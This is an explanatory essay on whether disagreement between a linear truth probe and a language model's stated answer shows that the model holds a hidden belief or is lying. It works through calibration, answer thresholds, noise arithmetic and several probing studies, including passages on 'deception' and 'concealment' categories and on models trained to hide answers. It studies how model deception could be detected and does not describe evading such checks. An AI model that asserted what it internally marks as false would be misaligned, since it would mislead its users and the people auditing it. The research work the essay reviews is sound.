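# Why disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is weak evidence of hidden belief

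## Probe readings, stated answers and the inference to hidden belief

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Researchers have two ways of finding out whether a model treats a statement as true. They can ask it, or they can record the numbers it computes while processing the statement and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell whether the statement is true using only those numbers. Sometimes the two methods give opposite results, which is called a probe-output disagreement. For example, the model may answer that a statement is true while the probe classifies it as false.

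Some researchers have concluded from such cases that the model has a hidden belief that conflicts with its stated answer. Berger (2026) notes in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that work on deception in language models often relies on "lie detectors", meaning truth probes that flag a model's own outputs as false. If the inference to hidden belief is sound, an auditor with access to a model's internals could detect a lie without trusting the model's outputs. Otherwise, the auditor will accuse models of lying when they are only wrong, unsure, or answering a slightly different question from the one the probe addresses.

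### From text to activations to the next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the models of about 7 billion parameters that feature in the early experiments). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in those models. At each layer and each token position the model takes the current vector, combines it with information from earlier positions, and adds the result to the vector:

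$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l,\ \text{earlier positions})$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is that layer's computation. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Information flows only forwards through the text. In "The earth is round", an example from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the activation at "The" cannot reflect the words after it, but the one at "round" can reflect the whole sentence.

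After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

There is some reason to expect a language model to represent whether a statement is true, even though predicting text doesn't require it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this a misconception of the past, while a text with the true version is more likely to move on to the other planets. Distinguishing true statements from false ones can therefore help a model predict what comes next.

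### Training and reading a probe

The usual probe is linear. It takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. If true and false statements separate along $w$, then $w$ is a truth direction.

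To train the probe, researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model, record the activation, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model doesn't change during this training, and the probe receives only the activations. The researchers supply the labels, which record what is true in the world. A probe can therefore score well by detecting anything in the activations that correlates with those labels, whether or not the model treats it as truth. To check for this, careful experimenters test transfer, which is how well the probe performs on kinds of data that were not in its training set.

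Researchers normally read the activation at the statement's last token, because the model has not processed the whole statement before then. They agree less on which layer to use. Levinstein and Herrmann prefer late layers because they expect a model to process grammar and word meaning before truth. The very last layer may be too late, because it mainly serves to select the next token. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layer 20 of 32 in Facebook's OPT-6.7b (71% accuracy, against 64% at the last layer) and from layer 16 in Llama 2 7b (83% against 71%). In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between token positions. Many of these probes did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A reported probe reading therefore usually comes from one probe that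 researchers chose from many for its accuracy.

### Asking the model

The stated answer is what the model outputs when asked, and researchers can record it in more than one way. The most natural is to let the model write a reply and grade the text, but the reply depends on the wording of the question and on how the program picks tokens. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that a model can generate a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one, because it chooses one token at a time and never compares whole answers.

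When only two answers are possible, the answer margin keeps more information than the text of the answer. The margin is the logit for one answer minus the logit for the other, $m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$. The softmax formula gives $P(\text{YES})/P(\text{NO}) = e^m$. Margins of 0.1 and 5 therefore both count as "YES" if one looks only at the text, but at 0.1 the two answers are nearly tied, while at 5 YES is about 150 times as probable as NO.

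A third method is to ask the model to check an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True). This also works for open-ended questions, since the proposed answer can be one the model has just generated.

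The probability a model assigns to a whole sentence is a poor guide to whether the model would judge it true. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7b assigns "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". The false sentence is shorter, and people write it more often.

Apart from a rescaling step that many models apply before the output, each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, so the answer margin is also a weighted sum, like the probe's $w \cdot h$. Mechanically, comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer means comparing two weighted sums. The answer's weights come from training on text, and the probe's come from the researchers' labels. The two sums also tend to use different activations. The probe's is usually taken from a middle layer at the end of a bare statement, and the answer's from the last layer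 at the end of a question.

### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a fully inverted one.

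Halving all five scores leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but every score falls below 0.5, so the probe classifies every statement as false. Halving the scores has worsened the probe's calibration, the match between the probabilities it assigns and the observed frequencies. If a calibrated probe assigns 0.8 to a hundred statements, about eighty of them are true.

Language models' answers can go wrong in the same way. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES every time in a test of whether it could recognise validity, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its answer margin, the YES score minus the NO score, still ranked validity at 0.887, because the margin was usually larger where YES was correct, though it never fell below zero. An accurate probe would contradict about half of that model's answers, even though the model's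 own output scores already contained the information. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder fault in models further trained on human feedback. The models' probabilities were badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, the same for three different tests, largely corrected them.

### The claims that started the debate

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to find "what language models know, distinct from what they say". They trained their probe without truth labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' raw answers 62.8%. The size of this gap depends on how the answers are read. Moving the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often raised the models' accuracy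 to 67.2%, which closed about half the gap and left the probe with a small lead of 4 percentage points. The experiments included no model that was actively lying, as Burns and colleagues point out.

Azaria and Mitchell reported a wider gap the following spring. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7b. When they asked OPT-6.7b directly, it got at most 56% right with a few worked examples in the prompt and at most 52% without them. Their title refers to lying, though in the text they put "believes" in quotation marks. Answers barely better than chance point much more to a model that could hardly do the task when asked than to one that firmly asserted falsehoods. The probe also did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b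 had generated itself, the setting closest to catching a model in a false statement. Its best accuracy there was 64%, or 71% after they tuned the threshold.

Li and colleagues found a difference of 40 percentage points between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They took this as a sign that models may "know" more than they "say". But the probe classified ready-made answers as true or false, while the model had to write its own, which is a different and probably harder task.

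All these models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, but people still interpret disagreement between a probe and a model's answer as a sign of hidden belief. Some versions of this interpretation claim more than others. The strongest is that the model is lying, meaning that it represents the claim as false and asserts it anyway. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) questions this reading and sorts disagreements into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, of which only deception resembles lying.

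A more modest reading is that the model has hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when some score computed from its internals ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any score computed from its output probabilities. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a probe outperformed the output scores by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. They could compare the probe with only a few of the possible output scores, so a better one might shrink the gap. Even if no output score closed the gap, the result would concern how well two scores rank answers over many questions, and a model can fit the definition without holding conflicting beliefs about any of them. Dingeto (2026) similarly writes in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that models can hold "knowledge they do not report", but tests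 this on models that people had prompted or trained to conceal answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a traditional account in which self-deceivers intentionally bring themselves to hold two contradictory beliefs. Some philosophers say instead that self-deceivers hold only one of these beliefs and sincerely avow the other without believing it. *AI Deception* (2023) applied the idea of self-deception to language models, but it discussed misleading step-by-step explanations, not probes. The idea fits a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer only if there are grounds for treating the probe reading, and perhaps the answer too, as a belief.

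### The inference in five premises

To get from a probe-output disagreement on a particular claim to a hidden belief, one needs all of the following:

1. The probe tracks what the model represents as true on this item.
2. The stated answer is a verdict on the same claim in the same context.
3. Both readings are firm enough that the gap between them is not noise.
4. The information that the probe reads plays the role of a belief in the model.
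5. No explanation without conflicting beliefs fits the case as well.

High average accuracy supports premise 1 only in part. A probe that is right 83% of the time misclassifies about one statement in six, and we cannot identify those statements from the average.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because the two readings seem to be about the same thing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this problem for experiments that compare a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question. The later answer shows what the model favours after the easier question, but not what it believed when it gave the earlier answer. The same objection applies when a probe reads a bare statement but the model gave its answer in the middle of a conversation.

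Premise 4 introduces the word "belief", for which there is no agreed test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and uses working criteria instead. One of these considers what the model must have learned in order to do well on its training text. Smith and Chughtai (2025) go further and suggest that the facts about current models may not determine what they believe.

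On premise 5, Azaria and Mitchell offer rival explanations in "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". A model commits itself one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", hardly any true endings remain, so it may complete the sentence falsely even if its activations then mark the result as false. A true answer may also have many possible wordings that split the probability among them, leaving a single false wording as the most likely output. Random sampling may also select a token that makes the answer false. In each case, the probe could be right and the output wrong without the model having held two views.

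Factors other than conflicting belief can produce a disagreement, and these confounds can be grouped roughly by the premise they threaten. Poor transfer, negated or compound statements, and properties that merely coincide with truth threaten premise 1. Instructions, role-play and conversational context threaten premise 2. Measurement error, uncertainty and badly placed answer thresholds threaten premise 3. Information that the model does not use threatens premise 4, and differences in question difficulty threaten premise 5.

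## Measurement error, uncertainty and answer thresholds

Suppose a model holds one verdict on each of 10,000 statements and never hides it. A probe misreads that verdict for 10% of the statements, and the model's stated answer misreports it for 15%, perhaps because the wording of the question pushes the model towards "yes". If the two kinds of error are independent, the readings disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

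$$0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.22$$

This produces 2,200 disagreements, and none of them involves a conflict of belief.

If the model does hide its view on 2% of the statements, and the comparison exposes 95% of these cases, there are 190 genuine disagreements. The other 9,800 statements produce 9,800 × 0.22 = 2,156 spurious ones, so only 190 of the 2,346 disagreements, or about 8%, are genuine. The 95% figure is too high for these error rates, because errors can also mask a real conflict. A real conflict shows up only if both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 78% of the time with error rates of 10% and 15%. Using 78% instead of 95% lowers the genuine share to below 7%.

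Nobody knows the true rate of hidden conflict, so the 2% is only an illustration. If the true rate were 20%, just over half of the disagreements would be genuine. If it stayed at 2% but both error rates fell to 2%, a third would be genuine. Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence when both readings are very accurate, or when there is a separate reason to expect concealment, such as knowing that someone trained the model to conceal its answers.

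Independence is an assumption too. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they compare two imperfect tests for one disease, and the equations in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* handle it with a covariance term. For a probe and an answer with error rates $e_p$ and $e_a$, the result is

$$P(\text{disagree}) = e_p + e_a - 2\,P(\text{both wrong})$$

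If errors of 10% and 15% are independent, they coincide on 1.5% of statements. More overlap seems likely here because the probe and the answer both depend on the same model's activations, and tests that work on similar principles tend to make the same mistakes, according to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. But *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* shows that each test's error rates limit how strongly the results can correlate. In this example, the errors can coincide on at most 10% of statements, which lowers the disagreement rate to 5%. If they never coincide, the rate rises to 25%. Even with the greatest possible overlap, there are 190 genuine disagreements and 490 spurious ones, so only 28% are genuine.

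Overlapping errors also complicate the use of published error rates, because researchers usually measure those rates against facts about the world. If a model has learned something false, the probe and the answer may both be wrong in the same way. These shared mistakes raise both error rates without adding disagreements, so a calculation that treats the errors as independent can overstate how much disagreement comes from noise.

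Errors are also more common when a reading is close to its threshold, because a slight change of wording can flip it. If noise explains most disagreements between the probe and the model's answer, at least one of the two readings should usually be close to its threshold. Disagreements in which both readings are confident would be harder to attribute to noise.

### Confident contradictions in two early models

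Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas looked for such cases in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two models that are now dated, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used three datasets, each reduced to a choice between two answers. BoolQ contains yes-no questions taken from search queries. SciQ contains science exam questions, and for each one they kept the correct answer and one wrong option. CREAK contains true and false assertions written by crowd workers. The stated answer was whichever of the two allowed answers the model assigned the higher probability. They trained a linear probe separately on each dataset. They also tried a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's own, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples.

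| Dataset | Model | Answer correct (%) | Probe correct (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe did better every time, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. To explain this, Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each reading was. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the answers do well on different groups of questions, and the probe's group is larger. In "deception", both readings are confident, but the probe is right and the answer is wrong. They took this term from earlier work and did not mean to attribute intentions to the models. They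 consider such a contradiction necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had a significant number of them, but the probe also made many errors there, and the models' answers were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment and thought better prompts would likely change the distribution substantially, especially for CREAK. The best evidence for "deception" in these models therefore comes from the dataset where the prompts probably worked worst.

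The last column of the table shows that combining the model's answer with the probe was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases. The clearest gain was for GPT-J on SciQ, where accuracy rose by 1.9 points. This is also evidence against the idea that the answer is merely a distorted version of what the probe reads, since adding a distorted copy should not improve accuracy. Averaging two noisy measurements does improve accuracy when their errors only partly overlap.

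Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. The probe was well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas the models' own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. The comparison was also unequal, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples of the task and the model had seen none. When they trained GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers, its stated answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. When a probe outperforms the answers of a model that wasn't trained on the task, the gap may therefore only reflect the probe's training on labelled examples.

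### Statements on which the model has no verdict

So far the model has had a verdict on every statement, but there are many it has learned nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) created such statements for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. In "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", a program made up both place names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. They made up drugs, diseases and English nouns the same way, and searched for the names to check that none already existed. No model can have learned whether these statements are true, yet a two-way probe must still classify each one as true or false.

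A probe's scores for invented statements do not reliably fall near the threshold. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this by letting probes abstain. They used conformal prediction, which works out from a separate set of labelled statements which scores are typical of true statements and which of false ones. The probe abstains if a score is typical of neither or of both. In Llama-3-8B, most statements about invented cities still received scores typical of true or false statements. Across their 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often classified invented statements with confidence. Probes with a third category for "neither" did substantially better.

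A confident probe score can therefore contradict the model's answer even when the model has no belief about the matter. Middle scores are also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an uncalibrated 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate true from false statements of this kind. Made-up names are only a proxy for things the model has no information about, though, and it might represent a town mentioned twice in its training data differently from an invented one.

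Asking the models directly did not resolve the matter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a list of options that included "neither", but the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Small changes to the instructions sometimes altered performance considerably.

People answering surveys show a version of this problem called acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in language models and warned against questions of the form "don't you agree…?", because it is unclear whether "yes" then means agreement. In English the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of the human pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly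 towards "no".

A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements has no reason to share the model's preference for answering "true" or "false". If the model favors "true", for example, most of their disagreements will be over statements that the model calls true and the probe classifies as false. A preference for one word is enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks as if the model habitually asserts falsehoods.

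### A model that always answers YES

The model in the previous section that answered YES to every question is the extreme case. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, traces what happened inside this model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. Each of the 1,200 items gave premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half the conclusions were valid. The other half were invalid and differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as adding or removing a "not". A few of these invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid one, with two swapped.

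The model answered YES 1,200 times, and did so again on 503 further invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules. Swapping the order of the two options made no difference. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, which reversed the correct answers, the model still said YES almost every time.

They then trained a linear probe on the activations. The items covered 30 logical structures, and the probe was always tested on a structure it hadn't been trained on. It reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. It therefore disagreed with the model on roughly 600 items, and was nearly always right when it did. Someone who treats disagreement as hidden belief would conclude that the model recognised hundreds of invalid arguments but called them valid anyway.

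The answer margin offers a simpler explanation for the disagreement. It had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or any training, so most of what the probe found was also present in the model's own output. But the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold for answering YES, so the model answered YES even on the items with the lowest margins.

If the threshold is the trouble, moving it should help. Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule "answer YES if $m > 0$" with

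$$\text{answer YES if } m > \tau$$

and fitted the single number $\tau$ on 29 of the 30 structures, testing on the one left out. The best value was about 2.93. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with no change to the model and no access to its activations. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which uses only the fact that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. An older correction did not. It estimates a model's lean by giving it an input without content, such as a placeholder, and it reached only 55.9%, because the lean varied greatly from one placeholder to another.

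Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. Adding four examples moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The ranking of the items stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.79 between the ranks before and after. The examples mostly moved the margins back to where zero was a sensible threshold, rather than teaching the model to reason or getting it to reveal what it knew.

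The lean does not seem to come from the final stages of training, when developers reward models for answers that people like. Before those stages, the same 0.6B model already had margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered YES nearly every time. The corresponding 4B model was already well centred at that point.

To check that this result did not depend on one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, varying the phrasing, answer words and option order. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, even when the margin ranked the items well. The ranking varied much less between prompts than accuracy did.

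Another 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, with "B" standing for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With these letters, the larger models often ranked the items backwards. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, most likely because the model mixed up the letters. A good probe would contradict nearly all of the model's answers, and moving the threshold would not help.

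### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the margin to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative.

| Situation | Answer margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealment | near chance | ranks well | a method that uses the activations |
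| Absence | near chance | near chance | neither |

The definition of "concealment" refers only to how well the two scores rank the items, so a model may meet it without any disposition to mislead. A model meets the definition if the weights that produce its answer margin are badly aligned with information that a probe can find.

By this test, most of the 0.6B model's problem was miscalibration, and a small part was concealment. The concealed part shrank in larger models of the same family.

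| Model | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

For the two larger models, the differences are just distinguishable from zero. The 4B model answered 82 of the 1,200 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, it was wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. So the two disagreed on about 82 items, and the model was right on more than a third of them. Even with a probe this good, a disagreement on a particular item is only moderate evidence that the model's answer is wrong, and weaker evidence that the model believes something other than its answer.

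The probe's advantage over the margin was larger on a different task. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Villuri and colleagues took each wrong position from another item's correct answer, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which they count as absence. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That difference of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, so we can't yet conclude that output scores nearly always contain what a probe can find. The difference may be largest when the model has only partly worked out the answer.

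The test also requires an output score for the same question the probe addresses. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of the output signals they report exceeded 0.70. Those signals, such as the spread of probability over the next token, measure how unsure the model is about what to write, whereas the probe had learned to detect an error in the preceding text. The gap is therefore weak evidence of concealment, though it resembles it. Asking the model "Is there a mistake above?" and measuring the YES-NO margin would have been a closer comparison.

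### Answers in free text

In all the logic results above, the researchers could read the model's answer from two scores. When a model writes freely, other failures can look like a gap between what it knows and what it says. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 94.3% of the time when Villuri and colleagues restricted it to YES and NO, but only 84.8% of the time when it wrote its own reply, which put it below the smaller 4B model. In 113 of the 1,200 written replies, it used neither word, and the researchers scored those replies as wrong. Accuracy on the remaining replies was 93.7%. Comparing the probe with the 84.8% figure would have made a failure to follow the answer format look like hidden knowledge.

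They also examined the setting used in much of the earlier work, where the model writes an answer and a probe predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is correct. They asked models to write the conclusion of each argument. The probes seemed to predict correctness well, but so did a simple classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. When they marked answers by matching keywords, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. When two strong language models judged the answers, the text classifier beat the 4B model's probe by 0.947 to 0.818 under strict marking and by 0.970 to 0.837 under lenient marking. Adding the activations to the text features did not improve the predictions.

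These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so one could often see from the text that an answer was wrong. The keyword labels made this problem worse because they depended partly on the surface of the text, so anything that tracked the surface appeared to predict correctness. They marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict judges. A probe's success in this setting therefore cannot establish that the activations held knowledge of the right conclusion, although they may have.

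Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were artificial and in English, and that their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Part of the probe's success on the logic items also came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible.

### Separate directions for knowing and answering

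Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, locate the problem earlier in the model. They trained two probes on the same activation, taken just before the model picks an option. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. If the model simply chose the option it represented as correct, the two probes' predictions should largely match.

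The gap between the knowledge probe and the models' answers depended on the kind of question. The table shows the accuracy of the models' answers, followed by how many percentage points more (+) or less (−) accurate the probe was.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 (+21.3) | 56.7 (+19.6) |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 (+9.3) | 59.9 (+29.3) |
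| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 (+2.5) | 32.6 (+4.1) |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 65.2 (+0.2) | 54.7 (+0.2) |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 72.3 (−0.3) | 75.7 (0.0) |

There was almost no gap between the probe and the model's answers on the tests of factual knowledge. Disagreement alone reveals little, as the GSM8k results show. Qwen's answers and the probe differed by only 2.5 points in accuracy, yet they picked different options on about 40% of the questions. In at least 47% of these disagreements, the probe can't have corrected a wrong answer.

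Park and colleagues then compared the two probes' directions. Each probe has one direction per answer option, and these span a small subspace of the activation space. The average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 degrees in later layers, about the same as for random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with more disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen, but the Qwen result was not statistically significant. They conclude that the model represents both the correct answer and its eventual choice, along different directions.

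The angles are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular directions can also give correlated readings if the activations vary together along both. Park and colleagues did find correlated readings. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the two sets scored between 0.4 and 0.8, while random subspaces scored 0.2 or less.

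Their stronger evidence is an intervention called KAPPA. While the model is answering, it changes the activation $h$ as little as possible so that the prediction probe's reading matches the knowledge probe's:

$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}(k - p)$$

Here $W_p$ holds the prediction probe's directions, and $k$ and $p$ are the knowledge and prediction readings, each with one number per option. In the experiments, they also multiplied $k$ by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect. KAPPA, applied to six layers, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%.

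KAPPA's success shows that changing these directions changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had the right answer and failed to use it, because KAPPA passes the output of a probe trained on correct answers back into the model. When the probe is less accurate than the model, KAPPA lowers the model's accuracy. On GSM8k, Qwen3-14B answered 63.5% of questions correctly and its knowledge probe 56.6%. One-layer KAPPA raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered its accuracy to 53.0%.

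### What each account predicts

If a misplaced threshold causes the gap between the probe and the model's answers, the model's output scores should rank correct answers almost as well as the probe does. Fitting a new threshold should then correct most errors, and changing the prompt in a way that shifts the scores should change how often the probe and the answer disagree. If the gap instead comes from a separation between knowledge and prediction inside the model, the output scores should rank correct answers poorly, no threshold should help, and the gap should remain under prompts that remove the model's lean toward one answer. Villuri and colleagues call this second possibility concealment. The two accounts can both be right about different tasks.

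Park and colleagues took some care to exclude the first explanation. They tested 32 prompt formats, kept the one that produced the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders, which removes a preference for, say, option A. They also found that the prediction subspace lay 65 to 70 degrees from the directions that set the scores of the option symbols, so KAPPA did more than raise the score of one symbol. Directions learned on TruthfulQA, which had four numbered options, also increased agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, which had three lettered options.

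However, balancing the positions of the options does not remove a bias against an option's content. The correct choice is "undetermined" in about half of the BBQ questions, but Llama chose it 13 to 27% of the time and the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51% of the time. Adding a fixed amount to Llama's score for "undetermined" might therefore close part of the gap. Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with two other published methods for improving answers, but not with such a correction.

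Results on TruthfulQA are harder to explain by thresholds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared P(True), the probability Qwen2-7B gives to "True" when asked to check an answer, with a simple classifier based on the model's activations. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the classifier 0.91 to 0.97, so the classifier had little or no advantage. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the classifier reached 0.93. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because P(True) ranked the answers no better than chance and a new threshold leaves the ranking unchanged.

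But even this does not imply a hidden belief in the correct answer. *The Confidence Manifold* argues that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects what it believes and the classifier detects whether that belief is correct. On this view, the model holds only the false belief, but it also has internal information that correlates with correctness.

The gap on TruthfulQA narrows in larger models. Park and colleagues report 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 14.2 for Qwen3-14B and 9.6 for Qwen3-32B. The remainder in the logic task also shrank with size, but it started much lower and had almost disappeared by 8 billion parameters.

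## Probes that fail on new datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out items, which are statements from the same dataset that they left out of training. This shows whether the probe has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it detects truth or something else that coincides with truth throughout the dataset.

A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that the activations of true statements lie 1 unit further than those of false ones along a direction that marks truth in every dataset. They also lie 3 units further along a direction that marks truth only in the training dataset. Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 along each direction, and the best linear probe weights the two directions 1 to 3. Let $s$ be the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. For bell-shaped scores,

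$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. On held-out items $s$ is 3.16 and the AUROC is 0.99. On a new dataset without the 3-unit difference, $s$ drops to 0.32 and the AUROC to 0.59. If true statements there lie 1 unit lower along the dataset-specific direction, the AUROC is 0.33, worse than chance. A probe that used only the general direction would have reached 0.76 on both new datasets. The model marks truth along that direction throughout, but the probe gives it too little weight.

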